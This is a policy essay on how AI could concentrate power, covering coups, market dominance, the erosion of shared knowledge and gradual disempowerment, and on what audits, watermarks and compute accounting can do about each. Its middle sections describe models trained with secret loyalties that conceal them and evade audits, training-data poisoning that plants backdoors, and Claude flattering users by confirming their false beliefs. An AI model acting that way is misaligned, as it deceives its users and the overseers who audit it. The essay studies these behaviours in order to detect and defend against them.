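*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that the need for accomplices has always protected countries against a seizure of power. A plotter needs soldiers to take government buildings and officials to keep the state running, and any of them may refuse or warn others. If AI systems can do this work, the plotter no longer has to persuade those people.

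Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, each has a 1% chance of refusing, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI takes over all but ten of the jobs, the chance rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Real coups can succeed despite some refusals, and soldiers are influenced by what other soldiers do, so the true change would be less extreme.

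Davidson and his co-authors describe three conditions that would make such a coup easier. The first is a workforce of AI systems that openly obeys a single leader, such as an army of drones that follows the president's orders whether or not they are lawful. The second is hidden loyalty, where systems that seem to serve everyone secretly work for whoever tampered with their training. If these systems help build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. The third is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials might have far stronger AI than anyone else and use it to plan, hack or design weapons before outsiders know it exists.

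There are good reasons to doubt that AI will make coups easier. Robots can do little of the physical work of holding a capital city, and the plotters' opponents would have AI too. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their situation to scheme for somebody without being prompted, though they expect this may change soon. AI could also make coups harder if drones that reject unlawful orders took the place of soldiers, who may obey when their families are threatened.

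A coup resembles misuse in that removing the plotter would prevent it, but the risk is also structural because the next ambitious leader would have the same obedient AI workforce and just as few people to persuade. To reduce that risk, a tool has to increase the number of people who can refuse to cooperate.

### What chip records leave out

Compute accounting suits market dominance best, since building a leading model takes a great many chips. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the chips, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000, compared with 10,000 for a monopoly. The 2023 US merger guidelines treated any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

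The concentration index depends on whether the register lists the chips' owners or their users. If the firm with 20% rents all its chips from the firm with 40%, the index is 3,000 by user but 4,600 by owner, because the largest firm then has 60%. The higher figure is the better warning if the owner could end the lease as soon as its tenant became a serious competitor. A useful register would therefore need to include leases and their terms.

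Even a complete register of chips would reveal little about a possible seizure of power. Two companies could each have 100,000 chips, but one might require two departments to approve any large job while the other lets its chief executive order one privately. Auditors have to look inside the company to find such differences in permissions and habits. Chip records can give them a lead, because a secret project that used 5,000 of the chips would appear as computing that no department could explain, if the amount exceeded the margin of error.

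### Testing models for hidden loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. If a company wrote the same favouritism into its published rules, critics and customers could object. The paper mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. An auditor would want to explain this behaviour, though it does not prove a plot.

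In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested whether auditors could catch models with a secret loyalty. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty showed in about 70% of conversations meant to bring it out, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the cue.

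In these black-box audits, auditors could question the model but not look inside it. They used five techniques, such as asking it directly and making it continue an answer they had begun. Some auditors knew only that hidden aims or secret loyalties were possible, and others also knew the cue. Neither group found the loyalty in 3,150 responses from seven versions of the model. When auditors knew the politician's name, the best technique worked 17% of the time on one version, but they still found nothing with most combinations of technique and version.

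Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI system that conducts audit conversations autonomously. It reliably distinguished loyal models from ordinary ones only when given both the politician and the cue. Even then, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of the conversations before any loyalty training. An auditor therefore has to repeat the test with other politicians' names. In one such comparison, the five simpler techniques brought out the behaviour 18% of the time for the right politician and 4 to 8% of the time for four others.

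Checking every possible suspect soon takes a lot of testing. With 50 possible beneficiaries, 100 possible cues and 20 conversations for each pair, an auditor would need 100,000 conversations. The auditor would do better to start with the people who could have influenced the training and would gain from a model loyal to them.

Auditors can also search the training data. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and rate how worrying they were. When 12.5% of the data promoted the loyalty, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were real examples. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at about 3% it was one of three, but one real example is enough to start an investigation.

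But 100 random conversations at the lowest rate would contain about three real examples, so the AI reader probably gave most of them a lower rating. An attacker could also disguise the examples. Simpler tampering needs far less data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger phrase) in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A random sample from millions of documents would almost certainly contain none of the 250, so the auditor would have to screen every document.

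In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of secrets. They produced 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best extra tool, which had a second AI write many openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% on the hardest models to audit, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger of two kinds of training in concealment.

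These averages include conspicuous habits such as constant flattery, so they don't measure how often an auditor would find a loyalty. A case closer to a loyalty is a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. When a tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. However, those models had the weaker training in concealment.

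It is unclear how much auditors gain by looking inside a model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for doing so raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowered it on those with the stronger training in concealment. Lamerton and Roger did not try such tools and hope they will do better. Stronger AI investigators might also do better than the one in AuditBench, which was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. But the researchers planted all the behaviours deliberately and narrowly, which may have made them easier to find than a loyalty spread through a whole model.

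For now, a clean audit is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden loyalty. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has one. If an audit detects 35.5% of hidden loyalties and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers that estimate only to 6.7%. If it detects 58%, the estimate falls to 4.5%. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want companies to prevent tampering as well, by restricting access to training and keeping records that nobody can secretly alter. They also want monitors that block harmful behaviour when the model is in use. They consider all these defences underdeveloped.

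### Internal use and approved models

Searching for misuse by insiders may be easier than searching for a hidden loyalty in a model, because using AI leaves records. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover this internal use, and their definition of misuse refers to malicious actors, who could include the company's own chief executive. Audit contracts should explicitly cover misuse by executives, because an auditor who thinks only of outside criminals may never ask what the executives are doing.

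Suppose staff and AI agents at a company start 10 million sessions a month, and 200 of them belong to a plot. A random sample of 10,000 sessions has an 18% chance of including any of the 200. If software instead screens every session and flags 80% of the plot's sessions and 0.1% of the others, reviewers would receive 160 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. At five minutes per case, the review would take five or six people a month, which a large company can afford.

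Careful plotters would split their work into tasks that look innocent one by one. Reading the full record may not be enough to catch them, since *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that auditors had difficulty even with complete accounts of a project. An executive with enough authority could also switch off the logging. Keeping a copy of the logs outside the company would help, as would a rule that no one person can run the strongest models without the usual safeguards. With these measures, plotters would again need the cooperation of some people who could refuse.

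Exclusive access is easier to measure. An auditor could test the company's best internal model against the best one outsiders can use, and report the gap to several independent bodies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing the capabilities themselves among several institutions, so that no single group has them alone. Sharing would also spread dangerous capabilities, so it suits defensive uses, such as finding software flaws, better than weapons design.

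Verification can show that the model in use is the one that somebody approved. The developer makes a cryptographic commitment to the approved file, and secure hardware later confirms that the running model matches it. This detects a swap after approval, but if the approved model already had a built-in loyalty to someone, the hardware would still certify it. The check also has to cover operators' instructions to the model, because a few sentences can change whom it obeys.

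Testing AI systems and checking which versions are in use would be most useful against AI that is openly obedient to one leader, because nobody would have to uncover a secret. A legislature could test a military system on a list of unlawful orders, approve it only if it refuses them, and send inspectors to confirm that the army uses that version. The hard part is deciding what counts as unlawful, since in many coups both sides claim to be acting lawfully.

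### How the tools can concentrate power

Small firms find it harder to pay the cost of complying with rules. If the four firms instead had 40, 30, 20 and 10% of sales, the index would be 3,000. If compliance costs then drove out the smallest firm and the others divided its customers in proportion to their size, their shares would become 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2%, and the index would rise to about 3,580. If all its customers went to the largest firm, the index would rise to 3,800. Under the 2023 merger guidelines, a merger in such a concentrated market was presumed harmful if it added more than 100 points to the index.

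Audit fees are a danger mainly to firms well behind the frontier. Brundage and colleagues expect a demanding audit to cost roughly $3 million a year, which would be 0.3% of sales for a developer that sells $1 billion a year and 30% for a start-up that sells $10 million. Delayed releases or a requirement to buy special chips could cost the leading firms much more than audits would.

Limits on computing can entrench the leaders even if compliance costs nothing. Suppose one developer uses 100,000 chips for research and another uses 20,000, and a regulator tells both to halve their use. The leader can still use five times as many chips, and its rival can no longer buy more to catch up. An equal cap of 50,000 would restrain the leader and leave the rival room to grow. A ban on training stronger models also lets the company with the best model keep it while stopping everyone else from building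 its equal. This is close to the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

Monitoring equipment can also be used for spying. A power meter reveals little, but a network tap may copy what a journalist or an opposition party asked a model. Signed records of every job could show a government which of its critics were using AI, and for what. If chips also needed an official licence to keep running, the government could cut its opponents off. The officials who introduced each feature might have a sound purpose for it, but their successors would inherit the equipment and could misuse it.

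### Replies to these dangers

The usual answer to compliance costs is to exempt small firms. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne apply their requirements only to the most advanced systems. This threshold protects the start-up with sales of $10 million, but not the smallest of the four firms if its models are as advanced as its competitors'. Exempting that firm would leave a leading developer unchecked, so charging every firm the same percentage of its sales for inspections would work better in that case.

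Privacy-preserving checks are the main answer to concerns about surveillance. An inspector checking whether a company kept to its quota needs only a yes or a no, and a neutral data centre could provide that without releasing any customer's data. The method works less well for internal use, where somebody has to read what people wrote. A government could also change the monitoring software later to collect more data, so companies and their customers should be able to check that the equipment is running the published version.

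Shared control makes it harder for one body to abuse its access. Suppose a ministry, a court and a parliamentary committee each hold a key to the monitoring system, and each has a 20% chance of falling under a plotter's influence. The risk of abuse is 10.4% if any two keys open the system and 0.8% if all three are needed, compared with 20% for a single key-holder. But requiring all three keys would also let any one captured body block a legitimate inspection, and the chance that at least one is captured is about 49%. These figures hold only if the bodies would be captured independently, which is least likely during a coup. Auditors need a similar check, and Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

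Governments could also provide computing power to people who can't afford it. If a government bought a tenth of all the chips and lent them equally to ten universities and start-ups, the index by user would fall from 3,000 to 2,440. With 1% of the chips each, the ten couldn't compete at the frontier, but they could test the leading firms' claims and train independent experts. The government would still own the chips, so this policy would weaken the largest firms partly by strengthening the state. An independent board that allocated the chips under long contracts would make it harder for ministers to reward their friends.

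### A verdict for each route

Compute accounting reaches the first grade for market dominance, as long as the register records who leases chips as well as who owns them. Competition authorities could use it to block a merger or stop a chip owner from cutting off a rival, which would make some rules enforceable. But a firm that grows by selling better models usually breaks no law, so there is no agreed limit on most of the growth that matters. None of the four tools removes the incentive to grow, and badly designed rules could help the largest firms.

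The tools are most useful against a seizure of power by a small group inside a company. Only a few companies have the necessary AI, so a regulator could require all of them to keep outside copies of their logs, share control of their strongest models and disclose what those models can do. These requirements would reach the second grade, which may be enough here because a careful company loses little by complying. Tests for hidden loyalties do not yet reach the first grade. The tools' usefulness against a president or a general depends on whether courts and legislators can inspect the government's AI without permission from the person they suspect.

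The tools can do almost nothing when a state is becoming less dependent on its people. None of them measures that dependence, and the government that would have to accept a limit also commands the inspectors. Monitoring hardware could speed the process up, because a state that can watch its citizens through their chips needs fewer police officers and informers, who might refuse to cooperate.

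## What the tools can do about the erosion of shared knowledge

Citizens can restrain a powerful company or government only if they can find out what it is doing. The erosion of shared knowledge makes that harder, but it is too broad to measure as a whole. It is easier to assess as five processes, each driven by its own quantity.

AI-written content can crowd out human work. A website that uses AI to summarise council meetings for almost nothing takes readers from the newspaper that pays a reporter to attend, until the newspaper stops sending one. The harm depends on how much original reporting and research people still do, which the AI share of published articles measures poorly. If AI wrote 600 of this year's 1,000 articles, people wrote the other 400, but that could be as many as they wrote last year or half as many.

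People can also give up on checking, because it takes time and seems pointless when fakes are hard to spot or when an AI system is nearly always right. The important measure is how many errors people still catch.

When many people rely on a few AI systems as authorities, they tend to make the same errors at the same time. Suppose 100 newspapers each get a fact wrong 5% of the time, independently. More than half of them will almost never be wrong at once. If all 100 rely on one AI system that is wrong 2% of the time, each newspaper becomes more accurate, but 2% of the time they are all wrong and no competitor corrects them.

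Persuasion at scale does harm when people adopt the views of whoever has the best persuader rather than whoever has the better case. Flattering or distorted advice in private conversations can also leave many people with false beliefs that nobody else hears about. The quantities to measure here are how often such advice occurs and how badly it misleads.

### How watermarks and signed records work

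The best-known technical response is to mark AI-made content. Watermarks and signed records are forms of verification, used here to check where content came from.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often has several equally good candidates. It normally picks among them at random, but a watermark makes the choice depend on a secret key and the preceding words. SynthID-Text, which Google published and uses in its Gemini products, scores each candidate with the key and then picks one through a knockout tournament in which higher scores win. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can recompute the scores and check whether their average is higher than chance would produce.

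Suppose each word scores 0 or 1, ordinary text averages 0.5, and the watermark raises the average to 0.55. In 100 words, chance commonly moves the average by 0.05, so the watermark is hard to detect. In 1,000 words, chance moves it by only about 0.016, so the watermark is detectable. Code and short factual answers carry weaker watermarks because they leave the model less choice of words.

A watermark match shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Claude may have written the text or heavily edited somebody else's. A missing match does not show that a person wrote the text, since another company's model would use a different key.

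Signed records work better for pictures and other files. Under a standard called C2PA, the tool that makes a file attaches a short record of its origin and signs it cryptographically. Anyone can check the signature to see whether someone has since altered the file. However, a user can delete the record, and social media platforms routinely strip it from uploads, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a missing record is therefore suspicious only if nearly all content has one, whether AI made it or not.

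Signed records may do more to help honest people than to stop forgers. Camera manufacturers use the same standard, and a photojournalist, unlike a forger, wants to keep the record attached. The record can help show that a picture came from a particular camera, though the photographer could still have staged the scene.

### A detector and 1,000 articles

Suppose AI wrote 600 of 1,000 articles and people wrote the other 400. Half of the AI articles carry a watermark. A detector finds 95% of the watermarks and wrongly flags 1% of the human articles. It flags 285 AI articles and 4 human ones, leaving 315 AI articles and 396 human ones unflagged.

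A flag is strong evidence here that AI wrote an article, because AI wrote almost 99% of the flagged ones. But AI also wrote 315 of the 711 unflagged articles, or about 44%, so the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a person did. Better detection would hardly lower that share, because even a detector that found every mark and made no false accusations would leave 300 unmarked AI articles among 700 unflagged ones, or 43%.

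None of this helps a reader decide whether an article is true. If a tenth of the articles in every group contain a serious error, there will be serious errors in about 29 flagged articles and 71 unflagged ones. A reader who trusted only unflagged articles would be no better informed, and might check less.

### Marking in practice

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. About 190 organisations had signed a supporting code of practice by the end of July (Hamit, 2026, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*). The grace period for older systems ended on 2 December, and a provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

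Before the law took effect, *AI Watermarking* (2026) described industry marking as "limited but growing" and most common for images. TikTok says it has labelled more than 3 billion videos. Google has watermarked text in Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic is adding a version of SynthID-Text to new Claude models worldwide. OpenAI built a text watermark but decided in 2024 not to release it, partly because at its scale even a low error rate would mean wrongly flagging a lot of text. It has since signed the European code.

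The rules leave gaps. They don't cover people who use AI for private purposes. Publishers must visibly label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Software adds the watermark while it picks words, so a person who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

Image watermarks survive editing fairly well. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that Google's image watermark is more than 99% robust to common edits. Text watermarks are weaker. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two openly available models. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text, it found 39% of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56 to 59% at 400 tokens (roughly 300 words). It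 did little better than chance on code.

The next table puts their detection rates into the example.

| Marks the detector finds | AI share of unflagged articles if half of AI articles carry marks | AI share if all AI articles carry marks |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in the example | 44% | 7% |
| 59%, the better result at 400 tokens | 52% | 38% |
| 39%, the result at 200 tokens | 55% | 48% |

Full-length articles would give a detector more text to analyze, and companies may have better detectors than the simple one in this test. But writers can remove watermarks. According to the research that Nemecek and colleagues review, a watermark usually survives light editing, but paraphrasing with another model weakens it substantially and translation destroys it. A tool that claimed to remove Claude's watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, although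 nobody had published evidence that it worked.

Watermarks can also lead detectors to flag human work as AI-written. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press release drafted by a person and tidied by Claude could carry an AI mark. Anthropic replies that light proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's own words to detect. But it confirms that Claude's translations carry the mark, so a detector could flag a reporter's original work after Claude translates it.

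Outsiders cannot yet verify most of the companies' claims about their watermarks. Anthropic offers its detector only to eligible organisations such as regulators and media companies. Nemecek and colleagues note that a company could trace customers by giving each one a separate key, without adding anything to the text. Anthropic says its watermark identifies nobody, but an auditor would need access to the company's key records to confirm that.

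### How persuasive AI has become

Marks also do little against persuasion, since research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) cites this earlier research. Its own four experiments tested whether AI persuades better than skilled people.

In three of the experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk to a leading AI model or a person, and did not tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Across all four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

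| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Some returned after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, but still finished 4.1 points behind it.

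AI's persuasive advantage probably comes from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted AI made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

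In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations. A single conversation therefore changes little in the long run, but nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. The participants were also paid to keep talking to a stranger. Outside a study, many would have left the conversation, and a friend might have been more persuasive.

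Participants could hardly tell when their partner was wrong, which is the most worrying result for shared knowledge. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. If listeners cannot filter out errors, accuracy depends mostly on whoever builds and deploys the model.

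### What users ask Claude to confirm

In those experiments the AI was trying to change people's minds, but in ordinary use people often ask it to agree with them. In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for harmful cases in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The lead authors worked at Anthropic. No researcher read the conversations. One Claude model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger one rated the rest for three kinds of distortion, on a scale from none to severe.

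In reality distortion, Claude could leave a user with false beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion that they are being watched. In value-judgement distortion, the user hands moral judgements to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person. In action distortion, the user hands over personal decisions, often by sending messages Claude wrote. The ratings measure the potential for harm, and the researchers looked separately for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

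| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Rates varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some distortion, compared with under 1% for software development. Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

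The false belief usually started with the user, who offered a theory and built on it after Claude emphatically agreed. Users rarely checked what Claude told them against other evidence. Some treated Claude as an authority over their lives, addressing it as "Master" or asking permission for routine decisions, though severe cases of this occurred in about 1 in 3,900 conversations.

To study trends, the team rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had given a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common, rising sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics cannot explain all of the increase. The cause could be new models, different users, or people growing more willing to confide in Claude.

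Users gave the potentially distorting conversations more thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgements against their own values. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

The study has serious limits. It covers one company's consumer product and treats each conversation separately, so it could not track a person over time. People who rate conversations may not be typical. Claude's ratings came within one level of human ratings in over 95% of test cases, but that is a loose standard for rare events. If Claude wrongly rated 1 in 1,300 harmless conversations as severe, those errors could account for the entire measured rate of severe reality distortion. The summaries describe convincing examples,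 so many cases are probably real, but the exact rates deserve little trust until someone outside Anthropic repeats the work.

### What an audit of one developer could change

Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so an auditor could repeat their study. With the right access, they could draw a fresh sample, have people check the severe cases, and compare the rates before and after each release.

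An auditor could also examine what the company rewards in training. Developers often steer the main model with a preference model, a system that predicts which answers people would like. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt Claude into giving distorting answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest did little to change how often the answers were distorting. So ordinary training does not seem to cause the problem in these cases, but it does not correct it either. An auditor could ask the company to reward answers that send users back to evidence or to their own values, and then check that it did.

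Rivals might undo some of the benefit. Suppose a fix halves one developer's 76,000 severe cases a day, and a quarter of the 38,000 disappointed users take their question to a rival that tells them what they want to hear. The rival adds 9,500 cases, so the net reduction is 28,500 a day, which is still worth having. The greater danger is that the developer loses so many customers that it relaxes the fix.

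It is uncertain how many users would leave. The higher ratings suggest that people like being agreed with, but Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same people would have rated a more candid answer. Users' regret also gives a company a commercial reason to improve. If the company asked users a month later whether its advice had helped, it might find that more of them stay when the advice is candid. Asking later would work less well for false beliefs, because the people who hold them remain pleased.

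Anthropic calls reducing flattery "necessary but not sufficient" because users take an active part in these exchanges. It also says its safeguards mostly operate on one exchange at a time and can miss a pattern that builds up over weeks.

Auditing every large developer with the same test would weaken the pressure to flatter, because a company could show that its rivals' models mislead people more. A regulator could then set a maximum rate of distortion, but it would be hard to decide what counts as distortion. Few people would object to a rule against confirming a user's delusion that the neighbours are spies, but a rule about religious or political beliefs would give the regulator power over opinion, which could itself damage shared knowledge. Limiting unjustified certainty would be safer, for example by penalising a model for presenting a guess about an absent person's thoughts as certain.

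### Evidence that AI improves knowledge

AI may also help people know more. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and co-authors, which found that talking to an AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet, and one by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, which found that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Some of the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' own experiments made more accurate claims than the human persuaders. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with richer organisations. Anthropic believes the vast majority of AI use is beneficial.

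This evidence makes it implausible that AI simply makes everyone less informed. But AI only matched internet search, and other models in the persuasion experiments were far less accurate than the people. Costello and other co-authors reported in 2026 that AI can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. The effect of these conversations on people's knowledge therefore depends heavily on how developers and users direct the models.

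The studies also measure what individuals know, but erosion can occur in the system that supplies that knowledge. An AI system can explain a council's budget accurately to a million people as long as a reporter still obtains the budget. If the reporter loses their job, the explanations may stay fluent for years while the information behind them gets older.

### A verdict for each process

The tools can do almost nothing about the crowding out of original human work. The European Union can enforce its marking rule against large providers, but marks show where some content came from, not how much original work people still do. Surveys of newsrooms and research budgets would measure that better. Signed records could help reporters and photographers charge more for work they can prove is theirs, if buyers care.

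No tool measures whether people are giving up on checking. Auditors could collect a rough proxy from AI companies, such as how often users open the sources an answer cites. Researchers could plant harmless errors in test answers and count how many people notice. Either method might reach the first grade, but it is hard to imagine a rule that would make people check.

Reliance on a few authorities could become measurable fairly soon. Auditors could put the same questions to all the leading models and publish how often the models make the same mistake, while usage figures would show how many people depend on each one. Compute accounting adds little, because a count of chips does not show whose answers people believe. There is no agreed limit on how much a society may rely on one system.

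Pre-release tests of persuasion can reach the first grade, since the experiments show that researchers can measure how far a model moves opinions and how accurate its claims are. A regulator could require large providers to meet an accuracy standard in political conversations, which would reach the second grade. Campaigners could still switch to downloadable models, so the rule would not remove their incentive to use the most persuasive AI available.

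Audits are most promising for flattering and distorting advice. Anthropic has shown that a developer can estimate how often its chatbot gives such advice, and independent auditors who used one test for all the large developers would reach the first grade. The second grade needs a definition of distortion narrow enough to enforce. The third would require every popular chatbot to meet the standard, including those that attract users mainly by agreeing with them.

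## How gradual disempowerment works and how it could be measured

People can be well informed about their society and still lose the power to change it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that incremental improvements in AI could cause nearly everyone to lose that power, without a coup or an AI rebellion.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is that people make deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and part is that these systems have always needed people to run them. A company needs workers, so it has to pay them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Songs and beliefs survive only if people repeat them. Once AI can do this work, these systems need people less,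 and Kulveit and colleagues expect people's deliberate choices to carry less weight too.

### From replaced workers to lost influence

Competition starts the process. If one insurer uses AI to handle claims at a tenth of the cost, its rivals have to follow or lose customers. Engineers can copy an AI system in minutes, whereas a new claims handler takes twenty years to raise and educate. Students who expect AI to replace accountants may also choose to study something else, and the resulting shortage would give firms another reason to automate.

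People then lose bargaining power. Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from people's work and 30% from AI companies. A general strike that halves the work people do costs the government 35% of its revenue. If people's work later provides only 10%, the same strike costs 5%, and AI keeps the trains running during it. The government then has much less reason to give in, even though the right to strike hasn't changed.

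Oil states are a partial precedent, because they are funded by something other than their citizens' labour. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty as a result. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little political say. Oil states are therefore better evidence about lost influence than about poverty. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the incentives that helped create them.

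Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, a belief that made its followers unable to work or raise children tended to die out with them. AI systems can produce and spread ideas without that limit. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes critical of the argument, calls this a great point.

Losses in one system then spread to the others. Companies that earn money without employing many people can spend it on lobbying and media. Voters whose views come largely from AI may ask less of their government, and the government may write rules that speed up automation. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts in culture, because culture shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state. It cites as evidence that social media algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, but researchers still dispute the size of those effects. The process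 could also start in the economy, since a firm can replace its staff with AI to save money without any change in culture.

### Obedient systems and well-meant remedies

Gradual disempowerment can happen even when every AI system follows its instructions. An insurer might tell its AI to cut costs within the law, a hospital might tell its AI to get claims paid, and a ministry might tell its AI to draft rules that keep their disputes out of court. If all three systems do as they were told, after ten years the contracts and rules could be so long that only other AI systems read them, and a patient with a complaint might find no one who can explain or change the decision. Any of the three organisations could go back to human staff, but it would lose money to the other two.

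Gradual disempowerment may happen even while people remain involved throughout. Sharma and colleagues, who studied distorting advice in conversations with Claude, describe how such advice could contribute to it. If teams of people and AI produce work more cheaply than people working alone, competition will favour those teams even if their work departs from the values of people working alone. More and more important work would then express values that its human authors don't hold.

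Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the state replaced lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, the burden would shift from the economy to the state. Citizens would become more dependent on the government while it relied less on them. Workers who fall out with an employer can look for another, but citizens who fell out with the government would have no other source of income.

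People without wages will need money, so there is still a case for redistribution, but the timing and legal form of the payments matter. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes that governments tax AI use before they lose their incentive to share the proceeds. A later government could still repeal the tax. Shares in AI companies that citizens own outright would be harder to take away, though citizens would still rely on courts to protect their ownership.

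### Who holds the data

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each of the three systems. The table lists the main ones, with an assessment of who has the data and what could supply it.

| Proposed measure | Who holds the data | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy:** AI's share of output, separate from labour and capital | Companies and statistical agencies | Business surveys, with compute accounting as a rough check |
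| Major company decisions that AI mostly makes | Boards and managers | Audits of decision records |
| Money that AI spends without supervision | Banks and companies that use agents | Agent logs matched to payments |
| Wealth in AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Tax authorities | Existing statistics |
| **Culture:** popular content that AI mostly creates | Online platforms and AI developers | Watermarks, signed records and viewing figures |
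| How common and deep relationships with AI are | Chatbot companies | Usage records that auditors have checked, and surveys |
| **Politics:** complexity of legislation | Parliaments, in public | Analysis of the published texts |
| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | Courts, ministries, police and armed forces | Audits and agent logs, if the state allows access |
| Whether votes and other democratic means still change outcomes | Nobody has it ready-made | Research that compares public demands with results |

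AI developers hold little of the data needed to measure gradual disempowerment. An auditor at a chatbot company can count conversations about loneliness, but would need an employer's records to find out whether that employer lets AI decide whom to dismiss. Auditors would therefore also have to visit banks, ministries and large employers, few of which have agreed to let anyone measure their dependence on AI.

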